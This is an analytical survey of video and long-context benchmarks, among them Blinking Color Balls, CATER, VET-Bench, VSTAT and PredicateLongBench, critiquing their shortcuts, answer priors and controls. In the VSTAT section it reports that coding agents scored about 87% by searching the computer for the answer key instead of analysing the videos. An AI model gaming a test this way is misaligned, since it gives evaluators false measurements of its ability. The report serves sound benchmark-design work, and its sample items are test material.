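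The single out-of-memory mark on each chart fits the slot transformer, which has no reported success beyond 640 patches. It stores six vectors per patch, so 1,280 patches become 7,680 vectors. If its implementation stored every pairwise comparison between vectors as a 32-bit number, and used the batch size of 128 videos listed for the slot SSM, one attention head would need about 7.5 gigabytes at 640 patches, 30 at 1,280 and 121 at 2,560. A version of attention that avoids storing all these comparisons might well have finished. The missing results show that this transformer needed a lot of memory, but not how accurate it would have been.

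A mark of "Not converged" is also weak evidence about an architecture. The paper lists one learning rate for the slot SSM on this task, and several recall experiments have shown that changing the learning rate can turn a failure into a success. A shortage of training examples is less likely to explain a failure here than in the Arena, at least if the generator supplied new videos throughout, since the slot SSM trained for 300,000 steps of 128 videos, or 38.4 million videos counting any repeats.

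Two models get much worse beyond 320 patches, but the cause is unclear because the six lengths differ in both the number of frames and the grid. Going from 320 to 640 patches keeps the grid at 8×8 and doubles the number of frames, so the model has to handle twice as many colour events. Going from 160 to 320 halves the number of frames and makes the patches finer. The drop after 320 could therefore come from the greater distance, the extra events or the longer tracking. Comparisons within one chart are easier to interpret because the frames stay the same and only the grid changes.

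The advantage of separate slots is also hard to isolate on this task, because the single-state SSM has only one vector coming from the encoder and one going to the decoder, as well as only one state. Jiang, Deng and colleagues included a control for this on ordinary videos of white bouncing balls, but not on Blinking Color Balls. The control had the slot SSM's encoder and decoder but a single combined state. It predicted the balls much less accurately than the slot SSM, which is good evidence that the separate updates helped on those videos.

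RIM's failure is the most revealing of the five results. In the example images from the 80-patch version of Most Frequent Color, RIM puts the balls in the right places but draws them all white. It had learned how the balls move but nothing useful about their colours. Jiang, Deng and colleagues suspect that giving each module its own weights made training harder, and they point to the slot RNN, which shares weights across its slots and did better. But the slot RNN, unlike RIM, also updates every slot at every step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

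### How much the colours depend on early frames

White is a sensible guess for a model that can't work out the colours. The probability that a ball never lights up in N frames is

(1 − 1/m)^N

The task description doesn't give m, the number of balls, though the six slots suggest that it is about six or fewer. With five balls, a model that always answers "white" is right for 33% of them after 5 frames and 11% after 10.

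| Balls | White after 5 frames | White after 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 2% |
| 4 | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 40% | 16% |

The five colours share the remaining probability equally, so white is the most common answer only if its probability is above one sixth. Jiang, Deng and colleagues explain RIM's white balls by saying that white generally has the highest probability, which is true of the five-frame version with four or more balls. In the ten-frame version with six balls or fewer, white is less common than any single colour. With five balls in that version, the answer prior is about 18%, which a model can reach by painting every ball red.

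Because the generator picks balls and colours afresh in each frame, the later frames contain no clue about the earlier colours. It is therefore possible to calculate exactly how well a model could do from the last few frames alone. Take Earliest Color with five balls and five frames, and suppose that the model sees only the last two. A given ball stayed white through the three hidden frames with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and in that case the visible frames give the right answer. Otherwise its true colour is random. The model can still be right by luck, if the ball lights up in the last two frames (36%) and the first colour it shows there happens to match (20%). The best possible accuracy is

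0.512 + 0.488 × 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.547

The same reasoning gives the other entries in this table, except that after ten frames a colour is sometimes a better guess than white:

| Frames the model can see | Best accuracy, 5 context frames | Best accuracy, 10 context frames |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 18% |
| last 1 | 43% | 20% |
| last 2 | 55% | 23% |
| all but the first | 82% | 83% |
| all | 100% | 100% |

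The colour part of the task is a good test of whether distant evidence matters. Hiding only the first frame lowers the score by about 17 points, because that frame determines the colour of one ball in five. For a window of two frames, which is 32 patches on the coarsest grid and 512 on the finest, the long-range gain is about 45 points with five context frames and 77 with ten.

### Most Frequent Color is nearly Earliest Color

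Most Frequent Color is supposed to be the harder rule, since the model has to count. But the earliest colour wins all ties, so the rules give a ball different colours only if some later colour appears more often than the first one. That requires the ball to light up at least three times. When it lights up exactly three times, the second and third colours must match each other and differ from the first, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The probability is 32% for four times and about 40% for five. Weighting these by how often a ball lights up that many times gives the share of balls for which the rules disagree:

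| Balls | 5 context frames | 10 context frames |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

In the five-frame version with five balls, a model that has learned the Earliest Color rule would get 99% of the colours right on Most Frequent Color without counting anything. About one video in twenty contains a ball that the model would get wrong. In the ten-frame version, about a third of the videos do, but the model would still get about 93% of the balls right.

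The two five-frame charts are therefore nearly the same experiment done twice. They are useful as a check on each other, and they have the same set of failure marks, but they provide little evidence about counting. Jiang, Deng and colleagues tested ten frames only under Most Frequent Color, so their results can't show whether counting adds difficulty at that length either.

Earliest Color has a milder version of the same problem. A model might overwrite a ball's colour each time the ball lights up, and so report the latest colour instead of the earliest. With five balls, the two colours match for 79% of balls after 5 frames, because most balls light up at most once, but for only 50% after 10 frames. The longer version is therefore much better for distinguishing a model that preserves the first colour from one that replaces it.

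A designer can fix both problems by choosing the colours less evenly. For example, half of the test videos could contain a ball with the sequence red, green, green, so that the two rules clash. Every ball could also light up at least twice. The test would then have fewer easy answers without becoming longer.

### One score for two abilities

Jiang, Deng and colleagues distinguish two challenges in the task. The first is to find the balls and predict where they will be, which they call relatively simple because it mainly requires the last two context frames. Two positions give a ball's velocity, and the velocity gives its next position. However, the balls in their ordinary bouncing-ball videos have different masses. If that is also true here, the outcome of a collision just before the target could depend on masses that can only be inferred from earlier collisions. The second challenge is to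 find the right colours, which requires the whole context.

The image error combines placement and memory mistakes in a single number. During training, the model assigns each pixel to one of seven colours, presumably the background, white and the five others, and every wrong pixel counts equally, whichever mistake caused it. If a round ball is off by a quarter of its width, about 31% of its area is missing from where it should be and an equal area appears where it shouldn't, so the wrong pixels add up to about 63% of the ball's area. Misplacing five balls by this much therefore produces about as many wrong pixels as painting three of them the wrong colour.

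Squared error also depends on which colours the model confuses. Pure red and pure yellow differ in one of the three colour channels, while pure red and pure blue differ in two, so the second mistake adds twice as much error even though it is no worse a failure of memory. The error scores can show that the slot SSM produced better images than the single-state SSM on long inputs, but not how much of the improvement came from remembering colours.

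*Generative Video Transformer* (2021) tests models on videos of four bouncing coloured balls. The balls change colour at certain moments, depending on what happened at an earlier interaction. In the easiest version, this is the ball's most recent interaction, and in others it is the second or third most recent. In another, which interaction counts depends on which wall the ball has hit. The paper scores models using a classifier trained to identify a ball's colour from the image patch around it, and counts only the moments when the true colour changes. Balls usually keep their colours, so a model could otherwise score well by copying the previous frame.

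The equivalent for Blinking Color Balls would be to check the colour at each ball's true position and report the distance between the drawn and true positions as a separate score. The colour score could be split into balls that never lit up, balls that lit up once and balls for which the two rules disagree. RIM would do well on position, but on colour it would do well only for the balls that never lit up. The table of scores would then show this difference, which readers can currently learn only from example images.

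### Controls that would explain a failure

Because the limits for short windows have been calculated, a researcher could train a new copy of each model on only the last two frames and compare its colour accuracy with the limit. If the copy beats 55% on five-frame videos with five balls, something in the videos is giving away the answer. If a model trained on all the frames does no better than the limit, it isn't using the early ones.

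Pairs of videos that differ only in frame 1 would test the same thing without retraining. Changing the colour in that frame from red to blue changes the answer for exactly one ball under Earliest Color. It doesn't always change the answer under Most Frequent Color, so the designer would have to select videos in which it does.

The earlier control for patch size added frames in which nothing happened. On this task, a designer could also keep the length fixed and add frames with colour events:

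| Context frames | Grid | Patches | Colour events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16×16 | 2,560 | 10 |
| 40 | 8×8 | 2,560 | 40 |
| 160 | 4×4 | 2,560 | 160 |

A model that fails only in the first row has trouble with small pieces of balls. In the longer videos, only one colour event per ball would matter under Earliest Color, so extra frames would add distance and tracking but almost no new evidence. Under Most Frequent Color, every event could affect a count. With five balls and 40 frames, the two rules would disagree for about 45% of balls, and counting would become a real part of the task.

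Another set of controls would give the model the objects directly, one token per ball, in place of images:

| Input | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| A label and a colour for each ball | remember colours and apply the rule |
| A position and a colour for each ball, in shuffled order | also track the balls |
| Whole frames, one token each | also find the balls in the image |
| Patches | also put the balls together from pieces |

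With labels, Earliest Color becomes a form of associative recall in which the ball is the key and the first value paired with it is the answer. The designer can add filler to make all four versions the same length. A single-state SSM that succeeds in the first three rows and fails in the last has enough memory for the task. If it fails in the first row, better perception of the balls won't help. The four versions would also test slots more fairly. The main purpose of slots is to keep objects separate, and the second and third rows show whether that helps when the model has nothing to reassemble. Jiang, Deng and colleagues also tested most of these models on CATER, a 3D video task with hidden objects, but CATER differs in far more than the form of the input.

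A score for human viewers would help too. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), a suite of generated videos with questions about motion and physics, includes human scores for several of its tasks. On object tracking, people scored 84.4%, the best of eleven models scored 62.8%, and the models averaged 52.2%. On a task called blinking networks, people scored 97.8% and the best model 59.2%. Only one person answered each question, so the roughly 16 points people lost on tracking could be due to individual mistakes or to clips that are hard for anyone to follow.

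Some clips in Blinking Color Balls could be ambiguous. If a ball moves further between two frames than the distance to its neighbour, a viewer may be unable to tell which white ball is which, and even perfect memory would not recover the right colour. Because the generator has the true paths, a designer can count how often this happens and remove those videos before testing any model.

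## Following hidden and identical objects in video

The balls in Blinking Color Balls stay in view throughout, and the model has to remember their colours. In other video tests, the model has to track an object that has become hidden or looks the same as its neighbours. Such a test measures long-range ability only if no single frame reveals the answer. In ordinary videos one frame often does. For example, a picture of a pool is usually enough to recognise swimming. Designers can remove these clues by hiding the target before the clip ends, surrounding it with lookalikes, or asking about something that builds up over the whole clip.

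### CATER and its golden snitch

For *CATER*, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019) generated videos of simple solids moving on a table. They had noticed that on existing video datasets, models that classify frames one at a time did about as well as models that combine frames. Each of their videos has 300 frames, or about 12 seconds, and contains a small golden object called the snitch and at least one hollow cone. In the main task, the model must name the cell of a 6×6 grid in which the snitch ends up, and random guessing is correct 2.8% of the time.

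The cones make this difficult because a model has to work out which cone is carrying the snitch at each moment. Suppose a red cone covers the snitch, a larger blue cone covers the red one, and the blue cone slides into a corner. The snitch is now in the corner, although it was last visible in the middle of the table. If the blue cone then lifts off and lands elsewhere, the red cone and the snitch stay in the corner.

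The best model in the 2019 tests, a three-dimensional convolutional network that read clips of 64 frames and combined them with an LSTM, scored 60.2%. With 32-frame clips it scored 45.5%, or 28.8% when the researchers averaged the clips' predictions instead of using the LSTM. An object tracker that started from the snitch's true position scored 33.9%. Accuracy was lower when the snitch ended up under a cone, especially for the tracker. The networks also did worse when the snitch kept moving until late in the video, but this hardly affected the tracker.

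A network that classified single frames scored only 7.4%, but this doesn't show how well a model could do from the last frame. Girdhar and Ramanan averaged the network's predictions over 250 frames, and in many of those the snitch was somewhere other than its final position.

That frame often shows the answer. *Hopper* (2021) reports that the snitch is entirely visible at the end of 58% of CATER videos, and in the second-last frame in 14%. A program that found the snitch whenever it was in full view at the end, and guessed a random cell otherwise, would score about 59%, almost as high as the best result from 2019.

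*Hopper* also introduces a harder version, CATER-h, in which the moment when the snitch was last visible is spread roughly evenly over the video. The two datasets give very different impressions of how much the earlier frames matter:

| Model (2021) | CATER | CATER-h |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper's transformer | 64.9% | 57.6% |
| The variant labelled "last frame" | 61.1% | 41.8% |

The gap between the two models grows from 4 points to 16. Even so, 41.8% is high if the variant had no access to earlier frames, because the snitch is still in view at the end of only about one in 13 CATER-h videos. The score is probably this high because only cones can contain the snitch and a scene has few cones, so a model can pick one and often be right. Adding more cones could make this guess less useful.

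Scoring every frame, rather than only the last, shows which part of the problem a model can handle. In *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020) generated 14,000 videos in the style of CATER and labelled the state of the snitch in each frame. They measured how well a model's predicted box overlapped the true one, with 100 for a perfect match. Two simple programs were scored this way. When the snitch disappears, the first starts a standard tracker on whatever object is at the snitch's last known position, while the second follows the object nearest to that position.

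| State of the snitch | Share of test frames | Tracker | Nearest object |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly visible | 64% | 90 | 90 |
| Behind another object | 3% | 54 | 47 |
| Under a cone that isn't moving | 29% | 40 | 55 |
| Under a moving cone | 4% | 34 | 56 |
| All frames | 100% | 71 | 77 |

The tracker's overall score of 71 comes mostly from frames in which the snitch is visible. The hardest case, in which an invisible object moves, makes up only 4% of frames and barely affects the average.

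### Slot models on CATER

Jiang, Deng and colleagues tested their slot SSM on CATER in 2024, along with an object-centric version in which the slots compete for each part of the image. They divided each video into 50 segments of six frames and gave the model one frame from each. CATER's generator fits every action into a 30-frame interval, so each action appears in at most five of the model's input frames.

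They trained each model twice, once from scratch and once after pretraining it to reconstruct frames of the videos.

| Model (2024) | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state SSM | 10.27% | 41.15% |
| Slot transformer | 41.09% | 49.21% |
| Slot SSM | 25.64% | 54.73% |
| Object-centric slot SSM | 61.58% | 69.27% |

Pretraining more than doubles the slot SSM's score and moves it ahead of the slot transformer. As with the Long Range Arena, comparing only models trained from scratch would have favoured a different model. Jiang, Deng and colleagues suggest that the transformer is easier to train from scratch because it has direct access to all previous states.

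A model can score 59% just by finding the snitch when it is visible in the last frame, and only the object-centric version scores higher. The other models may have failed to locate a small golden object even when it was visible, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they follow a hidden one. Competition between slots may help mainly by separating the snitch from the rest of the scene. Reporting separate scores for videos with a visible and a hidden snitch would show whether the object-centric version is also better at tracking.

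### Identical cups and cards

The objects in Shamsian and colleagues' videos all look different. If a red cone covers the snitch, a model can often look for the red cone in the last frame instead of tracking the movements in between. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) studied vision-language models (language models that also accept images or video) and found that real videos allow the same shortcut.

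Their first evidence came from the Perception Test, a video benchmark with 189 real recordings of cup games in its test set. Some of the cups were transparent, and others were different enough to recognise after the shuffle. Liu and Lee removed the videos with such clues, which left 107, and then narrowed these to 65 with exactly three cups and at least one swap. The score of Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model from late 2025, fell at each step:

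| Videos | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 80% |
| 107 without appearance clues | 36.45% |
| 65 with three cups and at least one swap | 30.77% |

Guessing among three cups scores 33.3%, so the model's apparent skill at tracking had disappeared.

VideoReasonBench has a different leak. Its cup-game videos mark each swap with an arrow drawn on the frame, so a model can read the list of swaps without following any motion. The older Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on this benchmark but was near chance on videos without arrows.

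In March 2026, Liu and Lee published VET-Bench, a generated test without either kind of clue. It has 50 videos of a ball under one of three identical cups and 50 of a queen among three playing cards, which are face down during the shuffle. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and has five swaps. No single frame shows both where the target started and where it went.

As in Blinking Color Balls, identical objects become ambiguous if they move too far between frames, so Liu and Lee set a limit. If d is the furthest any object moves between consecutive frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects, then

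2d < Δ

Under this condition, the nearest object in the next frame is always the same object. Each swap takes two seconds, and Liu and Lee say that one frame per second is enough to follow it. This seems too low if the cups circle each other at a steady speed. In one second, each cup would make a quarter turn and move about 0.7 times the distance between them, which is over the limit of 0.5. A model would need more than 1.5 frames per second to meet the condition. A designer should check the condition on the frames that the model receives, because sampling may remove information that the full video contains.

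### From chance to 100% in seven months

All the existing models that Liu and Lee tested scored near the 33% expected from guessing. On 50 videos, guessing can easily produce scores between 20% and 46%, so small differences between the models don't show that one is better than another. Most models were nearly perfect when there were no swaps, dropped sharply after one swap, and soon fell to chance as more swaps were added. They scored about 50% with two cups and about 25% with four, which also matches guessing.

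The models' written reasoning failed in several ways. Some models answered immediately, and others described the shuffle only in general terms. The Gemini 3 models listed the swaps one by one and drew valid conclusions from them, but they often listed the wrong swaps and even invented some in videos that had none. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of those videos instead of at the end, accuracy was nearly perfect again.

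Liu and Lee connect these failures to the limits on state tracking described earlier. Their theorem applies to five or more objects and videos of any length, so it can't explain why models fail after one swap of three cups. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the final answers to 500 cup videos, and its error stayed at chance after 60 passes. They call this sufficient training, but 500 examples are few for this kind of task.

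Liu and Lee's remedy was to train Molmo2, an open model, to write down the target's path before answering. Molmo2 could already output an object's coordinates every half second, but it didn't do so when asked an ordinary question about a shell game. They trained it on 300 short texts, each with an invented path followed by the matching answer. The training took three minutes on one processor, used no video, and raised accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%. Evidently, Molmo2 could already track objects and needed to learn when to do so.

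*Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports newer results on the same test and on the 107 filtered recordings. The Gemini scores below come from the March predictions.

| Model | Cups | Cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (March 2026) | 34% | 40% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (October 2026) | 32% | 38% | 35.5% |
| Molmo2 with written paths (October 2026) | 92% | 90% | 32.7% |
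| Qwen3-VL-32B with an external tracker (October 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (October 2026) | 94% | 96% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6.1 (October 2026) | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solves VET-Bench completely, so the failures of March 2026 did not reflect a lasting limit of vision-language models. The real recordings had been public for years and might have been in its training data. To check this, Yang and colleagues mirrored the videos left to right, and GPT-6.1 still scored 91.3%. Open models from eight families still scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench.

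Molmo2 with written paths drops from about 91% on the generated videos to chance on the real ones. The GPT models also do worse on real videos, though GPT-6.1 only slightly. In the real videos, hands cross in front of the cups, and some questions require a position from the viewpoint of the person in the video. A high score on generated videos therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on real ones, even for the same game.

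VET-Bench can no longer distinguish between the best models, at least with three objects and five swaps. Its generator can add more objects and swaps, which a designer would need to do to find out where GPT-6.1 starts to fail.

### Recognising the target and keeping hold of it

Yang and colleagues also built a system that divides the work between a tracker and a vision-language model. The tracker follows every cup and draws a number on it. The model then answers one question, such as which numbered cup the ball is under just after it disappears. The final position of that number gives the answer.

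This design allows a useful experiment. Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B the whole video with the numbers drawn on it and changed only the question:

| Question about the same numbered video | Cups | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is the target, at the moment when this can be seen? | 100% | 100% |
| Which object is the target at the end? | 28% | 36% |

In both cases, the system then looked up the final position of the number the model chose. The model can recognise the hiding place when the evidence is visible, but it can't retain that information through the shuffle, even with a number on each cup. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B did better on the second question, scoring 46% on cups and 88% on cards.

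Yang and colleagues gave the two Qwen models 16 frames per second and larger images, but both stayed between 24% and 30% on VET-Bench. The low frame rate is therefore not the main reason these models fail. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 answers didn't help either.

The tracker lowered GPT-6.1's score on the real cup games from 92.5% to 71.0%, mainly because the tracks contained errors. An external tracker can be the weakest part of the system when the model already follows objects well.

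### Evidence spread over the whole clip

A shell game has only a few possible answers and one thing to track. Yu and colleagues published a broader test, VSTAT, in June 2026. It has 834 clips and 1,500 questions about processes such as typing a word, packing groceries or playing volleyball. The researchers generated 450 of the clips, took 304 from YouTube and recorded the other 80. To answer a typical question, a model must count the pages someone turned or identify the two keys a typist never pressed. The last frame rarely helps because the answer depends on events throughout the clip.

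Yu and colleagues also gave models the multiple-choice questions without the video and rewrote the options when a model could still pick the right one. People checked each question and answer at least twice.

| Result (June 2026) | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.8% |
| Answer prior | 37.8% |
| Best open model, LLaVA-OV-2-8B | 35.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores less than seven points above the answer prior, and every open model scores below it. The prior is high partly because numerical answers can earn partial credit. If the right answer is 5, a model that answers 4 gets more than half the credit, so guessing the same mid-range number every time can earn points on many questions. Comparing Gemini's 44.4% with zero instead of the prior would greatly overestimate its ability.

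On the generated clips, Gemini scored 38.5%, within a point of the prior, while people scored 98.0%. On the researchers' own recordings, Gemini scored 54.1%, about 20 points above the prior. The published breakdown doesn't quite match Gemini's average. Its three sub-scores average about 42% if we use the mix of questions that the other models' scores imply, which would make its lead over the prior smaller.

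Longer reasoning didn't help the models in these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.9% on its high thinking setting, slightly less than on the low one, and Qwen3VL-8B's score fell from 33.2% to 28.2% when the model reasoned before answering. In the researchers' examples, models used the extra text to describe events that never happened.

Besides removing clues from the frames, a video benchmark needs to keep the answer key out of reach of coding agents, which can write and run programs to analyse a video. In early runs, these agents scored about 87% because they searched the computer for the file name and the question and found the answers. Yu and colleagues then gave each agent a copy of the video with a random name in an isolated folder. On 39 questions with an answer prior of 50.8%, Codex with GPT-5 scored 53.4% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 37.6%.

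These scores predate GPT-6.1, and Yang and colleagues didn't test it on VSTAT. It solved a related task that Gemini-3-Pro had failed, so the gap between people and the best models may now be much smaller.

### Slower videos and written events

Yu and colleagues ran two controls to find out why Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. The first slowed the playback, because Gemini samples one frame per second and an event in the generated videos can last as little as 0.2 seconds. Repeating each frame of five-second videos five times made every event last at least a second, but the score rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%, with an answer prior of 39.2%.

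For the second control, they replaced the video with a written description of the same events in three generated tasks: a rolling die, a shell game and a ball in a tilting box. For the die, the text gives the three faces visible at the start, then each roll and the faces visible after it. The model has to count how often a hidden face lands on the bottom.

Gemini solved these tasks almost perfectly when given the events as text, which shows that it could remember them and update the state correctly. On video, its accuracy was much lower even for five-second clips, and it fell to chance for clips longer than ten seconds. This is strong evidence that the model's errors on these tasks come mainly from perception, not memory or reasoning.

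Perception here includes noticing a movement, deciding when it begins and ends, and recognising each cup in the next frame. A person has to do all of this to write "the left and middle cups swap". Text also takes far fewer tokens than video, so the text control reduces the memory load as well as changing the form of the evidence. The low scores on five-second clips make memory load a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

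Yu and colleagues also compared Gemini's written reasoning with the videos on 70 questions. More than half of its failures came from misidentifying events. In one shell game, it reported a swap of the left and right cups when the centre and right cups had moved. Most other failures came from confusing one object or person with another, such as volleyball players in identical uniforms. Gemini seldom updated the state incorrectly, which agrees with the result from text.

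Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that weaker models have problems beyond perception. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on the cup game when it was given a correct written account of the tracks without the video, but only 38% when it was given the same account with the video. A designer who uses text as a control should therefore test the text both alone and alongside the video.

### Occlusion in real footage

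Generated videos let a designer decide exactly when an object disappears, but real objects pass behind one another in less orderly ways. *StateTrace* (Han, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduces HSR-Bench, built from existing collections of real videos with many hidden objects. It has 1,427 four-choice questions on 1,384 videos, and more than 98% of the questions involve medium or heavy occlusion.

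The researchers tested open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Alone, these scored between 20.8% and 39.6%, when guessing scores 25%. Han and colleagues then added StateTrace, a system that tracks objects, records when and why each one disappears, and gives the model a summary of the relevant history. The best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, improved as follows:

| VideoLLaMA3-7B (August 2026) | HSR-Bench |
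|---|---|
| Alone | 39.6% |
| With retrieved supporting text (Video-RAG) | 42.4% |
| With selected parts of the video (FlexSelect) | 46.2% |
| With StateTrace | 64.2% |

Finding the right part of the video helps somewhat, but recording what happened to each object helps much more. Some of the gain may come from StateTrace's tracker and additional model calls, which improve perception as well as memory.

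HSR-Bench provides weaker evidence about tracking than VET-Bench because not all of its questions require tracking. One asks for the colour of a car that passes behind another, which a model can answer from any frame in which it recognises the car. This tests whether the model can find an earlier view of the car, but not whether it can follow a changing state. Others do require tracking, such as one that asks which cup contains some nails after several exchanges.

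Occlusion may also explain less of the difficulty than the benchmark's name suggests. VideoLLaMA3-7B scored 37.3% on the heavily occluded videos, only about two points below its overall score, so most of its errors must come from something other than the amount of occlusion. Asking the same kinds of question about objects that stay in view would show how much hiding them contributes.

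## Synthetic long-context tests for language models, and how well they predict other tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro could follow a shell game almost perfectly from a written list of events. But such a list is short, and the newest language models accept up to a million tokens, enough for several novels. To test whether a model can use that much text, designers usually insert facts into it and ask about them. The principle is the same as in the adding problem, but a pretrained model already has knowledge and ways of processing text that the designer didn't choose.

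### From one planted fact to the whole input

The hidden "magic number" in Allen-Zhu's experiments is a version of the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The planted sentence is the needle, and the tester varies its position and the length of the text around it. A model that has found the needle can ignore everything else. Later tests kept the planted facts but asked harder questions about them, as in this example about parcels:

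| Type of question | Facts in the text | Question | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Ada's parcel is in locker 17 | Where is Ada's parcel? | find one sentence |
| Several facts | the lockers of many parcels | Where are Ada's, Ben's and Cara's parcels? | find three sentences |
| Linking | Ada's parcel is with Ben's; Ben's is in locker 17 | Where is Ada's parcel? | use one fact to look for the next |
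| Counting | the lockers of many parcels | How many parcels are in locker 17? | check every parcel |
| Tracking | Ada's parcel goes into locker 17; a clerk moves it to locker 4 | Where is Ada's parcel now? | apply changes in order |

RULER (2024) broadened the narrow test of single-fact lookup by adding tasks with several needles, chains of linked variables and counts of frequent words, all at any length the tester wants. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that RULER showed most models could rarely use more than half of their advertised length. BABILong (2024) added the reasoning that needle tests lacked. It scatters the facts for 20 small reasoning tasks, such as chaining facts or keeping a list, through texts of up to 10 million tokens.

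NoLiMa (2025) removes another clue, the words that a question shares with the fact that answers it. If the text says "Mara's flat overlooks the Colosseum" and the question is "Who lives in Rome?", a search for "Rome" finds nothing. The model has to know that the Colosseum is in Rome. A model that doesn't know this fails for a reason unrelated to length, so asking the same question about a short text is a necessary control.

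A planted sentence can also stand out because it is out of place. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* with LongBioBench, in which both the needle and the haystack consist of invented biographies. They found that models retrieve numbers more easily than other kinds of information, and that out-of-place needles make the harder tasks easier. Allen-Zhu's comparison of magic numbers with birth years had a similar result.

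LongBioBench also includes two controls. At 2,000 tokens, almost every model was nearly perfect on every task except a deliberately hard one, so the models understood the questions. Two models failed when given the questions without the biographies, so they couldn't have known the answers already. At full length, three of the 18 models scored above 85% on finding and understanding facts, but none scored above 66.5% on reasoning about them, although most of that reasoning was as simple as subtracting two ages.

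### PredicateLongBench, with one item in full

Most of these tests become harder in several ways at once. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, try to change one thing at a time. Their main task is to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a long list of random strings. A short program can do this in one pass. Here is a small item built by their method, with four-letter words in place of their eight-letter ones:

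| Positions | Words |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | tulo kefa zibo bamu gori dexi lupe sano |
| 9–16 | acit rewo hiku nabe fosi wyda cevo imar |
| 17–24 | jund pilk vosh atep quto mirf oxel dral |

The question is which five consecutive words are in alphabetical order. The answer is "cevo imar jund pilk vosh", at positions 15 to 19. The word before the run comes later in the alphabet than "cevo" and the word after the run comes earlier than "vosh", so the run can't be longer. The words at positions 4 to 8 are a decoy that would be in order if "gori" and "dexi" changed places.

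| Property | Small item | Full-size item |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the list | 24 | about 26,000 (128,000 tokens) |
| Distance from the target to the end of the list | 5–9 words | random, up to the whole list |
| Planted distractors | 1 | 8 in the decoy version |
| Chance of success when picking any five adjacent words | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 26,000 |
| Chance of success when picking one of the planted runs | 1 in 2 | 1 in 9 |

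Because the words are random, always giving the same answer scores almost nothing, and the answer prior is close to zero. The target's position is also random, so a model limited to the last tenth of the list would find it about 10% of the time, and the long-range gain is about 90 points. However, all of the evidence is in seven adjacent words. The task therefore tests whether a model can search a long input thoroughly, but not whether it can relate distant parts of it.

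These are the scores of three leading models of early 2026, all with high reasoning effort and at most 16,000 tokens of output:

| Version of the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five sorted words | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys close to the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |
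| Twenty separate lists, with sorted runs across their borders | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Words from real documents | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49% | 36% | 11% |
| Real documents, decoys close to the target | 93% | 68% | 56% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the question differs. The generator makes the lists in the same way, and the planted run is the right answer in both. A model looking for a five-word run can stop when it finds one, but a model looking for the longest run has to check the rest of the list and keep track of the best candidate so far.

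A similar comparison uses an easier task, finding a sequence of five words in which each word contains given letters. Jain and Velingker asked either for any matching sequence or for all of them, though there was only ever one. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort scored 91% when asked for any match and 20% when asked for all. The prompts printed in the paper for the two versions are identical, which is probably an editing mistake, since the same prompt would be unlikely to produce such different scores. The exact wording of the harder question is therefore unknown.

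The effect of the scattered decoys is harder to believe. A random list of 26,000 words contains about 690 runs of exactly four words that are in order by chance, each one word short of a solution. Opus 4.6 scored 97% despite these, so eight more near misses shouldn't reduce its score to 1%. Even picking at random among the nine planted runs would give a score of 11%.

A leak in the generator may explain why scattered decoys affect results on the word lists but make little difference in real documents. The published procedure can be read as drawing the planted words from the list itself. If so, each planted word also appears elsewhere in the list, while every other word appears only once, and a model could find the target by looking for repeated words. Decoys would add more repeats and make this clue useless. In real documents, many words repeat even without decoys. The leak is unproven, but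 anyone with the data could check for it by counting repeated words.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini score higher when the decoys are placed close to the target than when the list has no decoys. Jain and Velingker suggest that the cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find quickly. If so, clustering helps the model locate the target, and the gap between scattered and clustered decoys overstates how much scattering alone lowers scores.

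The output limit also matters, since running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic task from 62% to 92%, but barely changed its score with scattered decoys. Jain and Velingker then used shorter words to fit 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 input tokens, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 92% to 10%. Two inputs with the same number of tokens can therefore require very different amounts of searching.

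### SYNC: several tasks on one text

A model may score 90% on a lookup test and 50% on a counting test because counting is harder, or because the counting test uses longer or more confusing texts. *SYNC* (Cao, Zou and Wang, 2025) removes the second explanation by asking different questions about the same text. In each of several domains, including graphs and translation, one task requires retrieval, another requires following several linked steps, and a third requires understanding the whole input.

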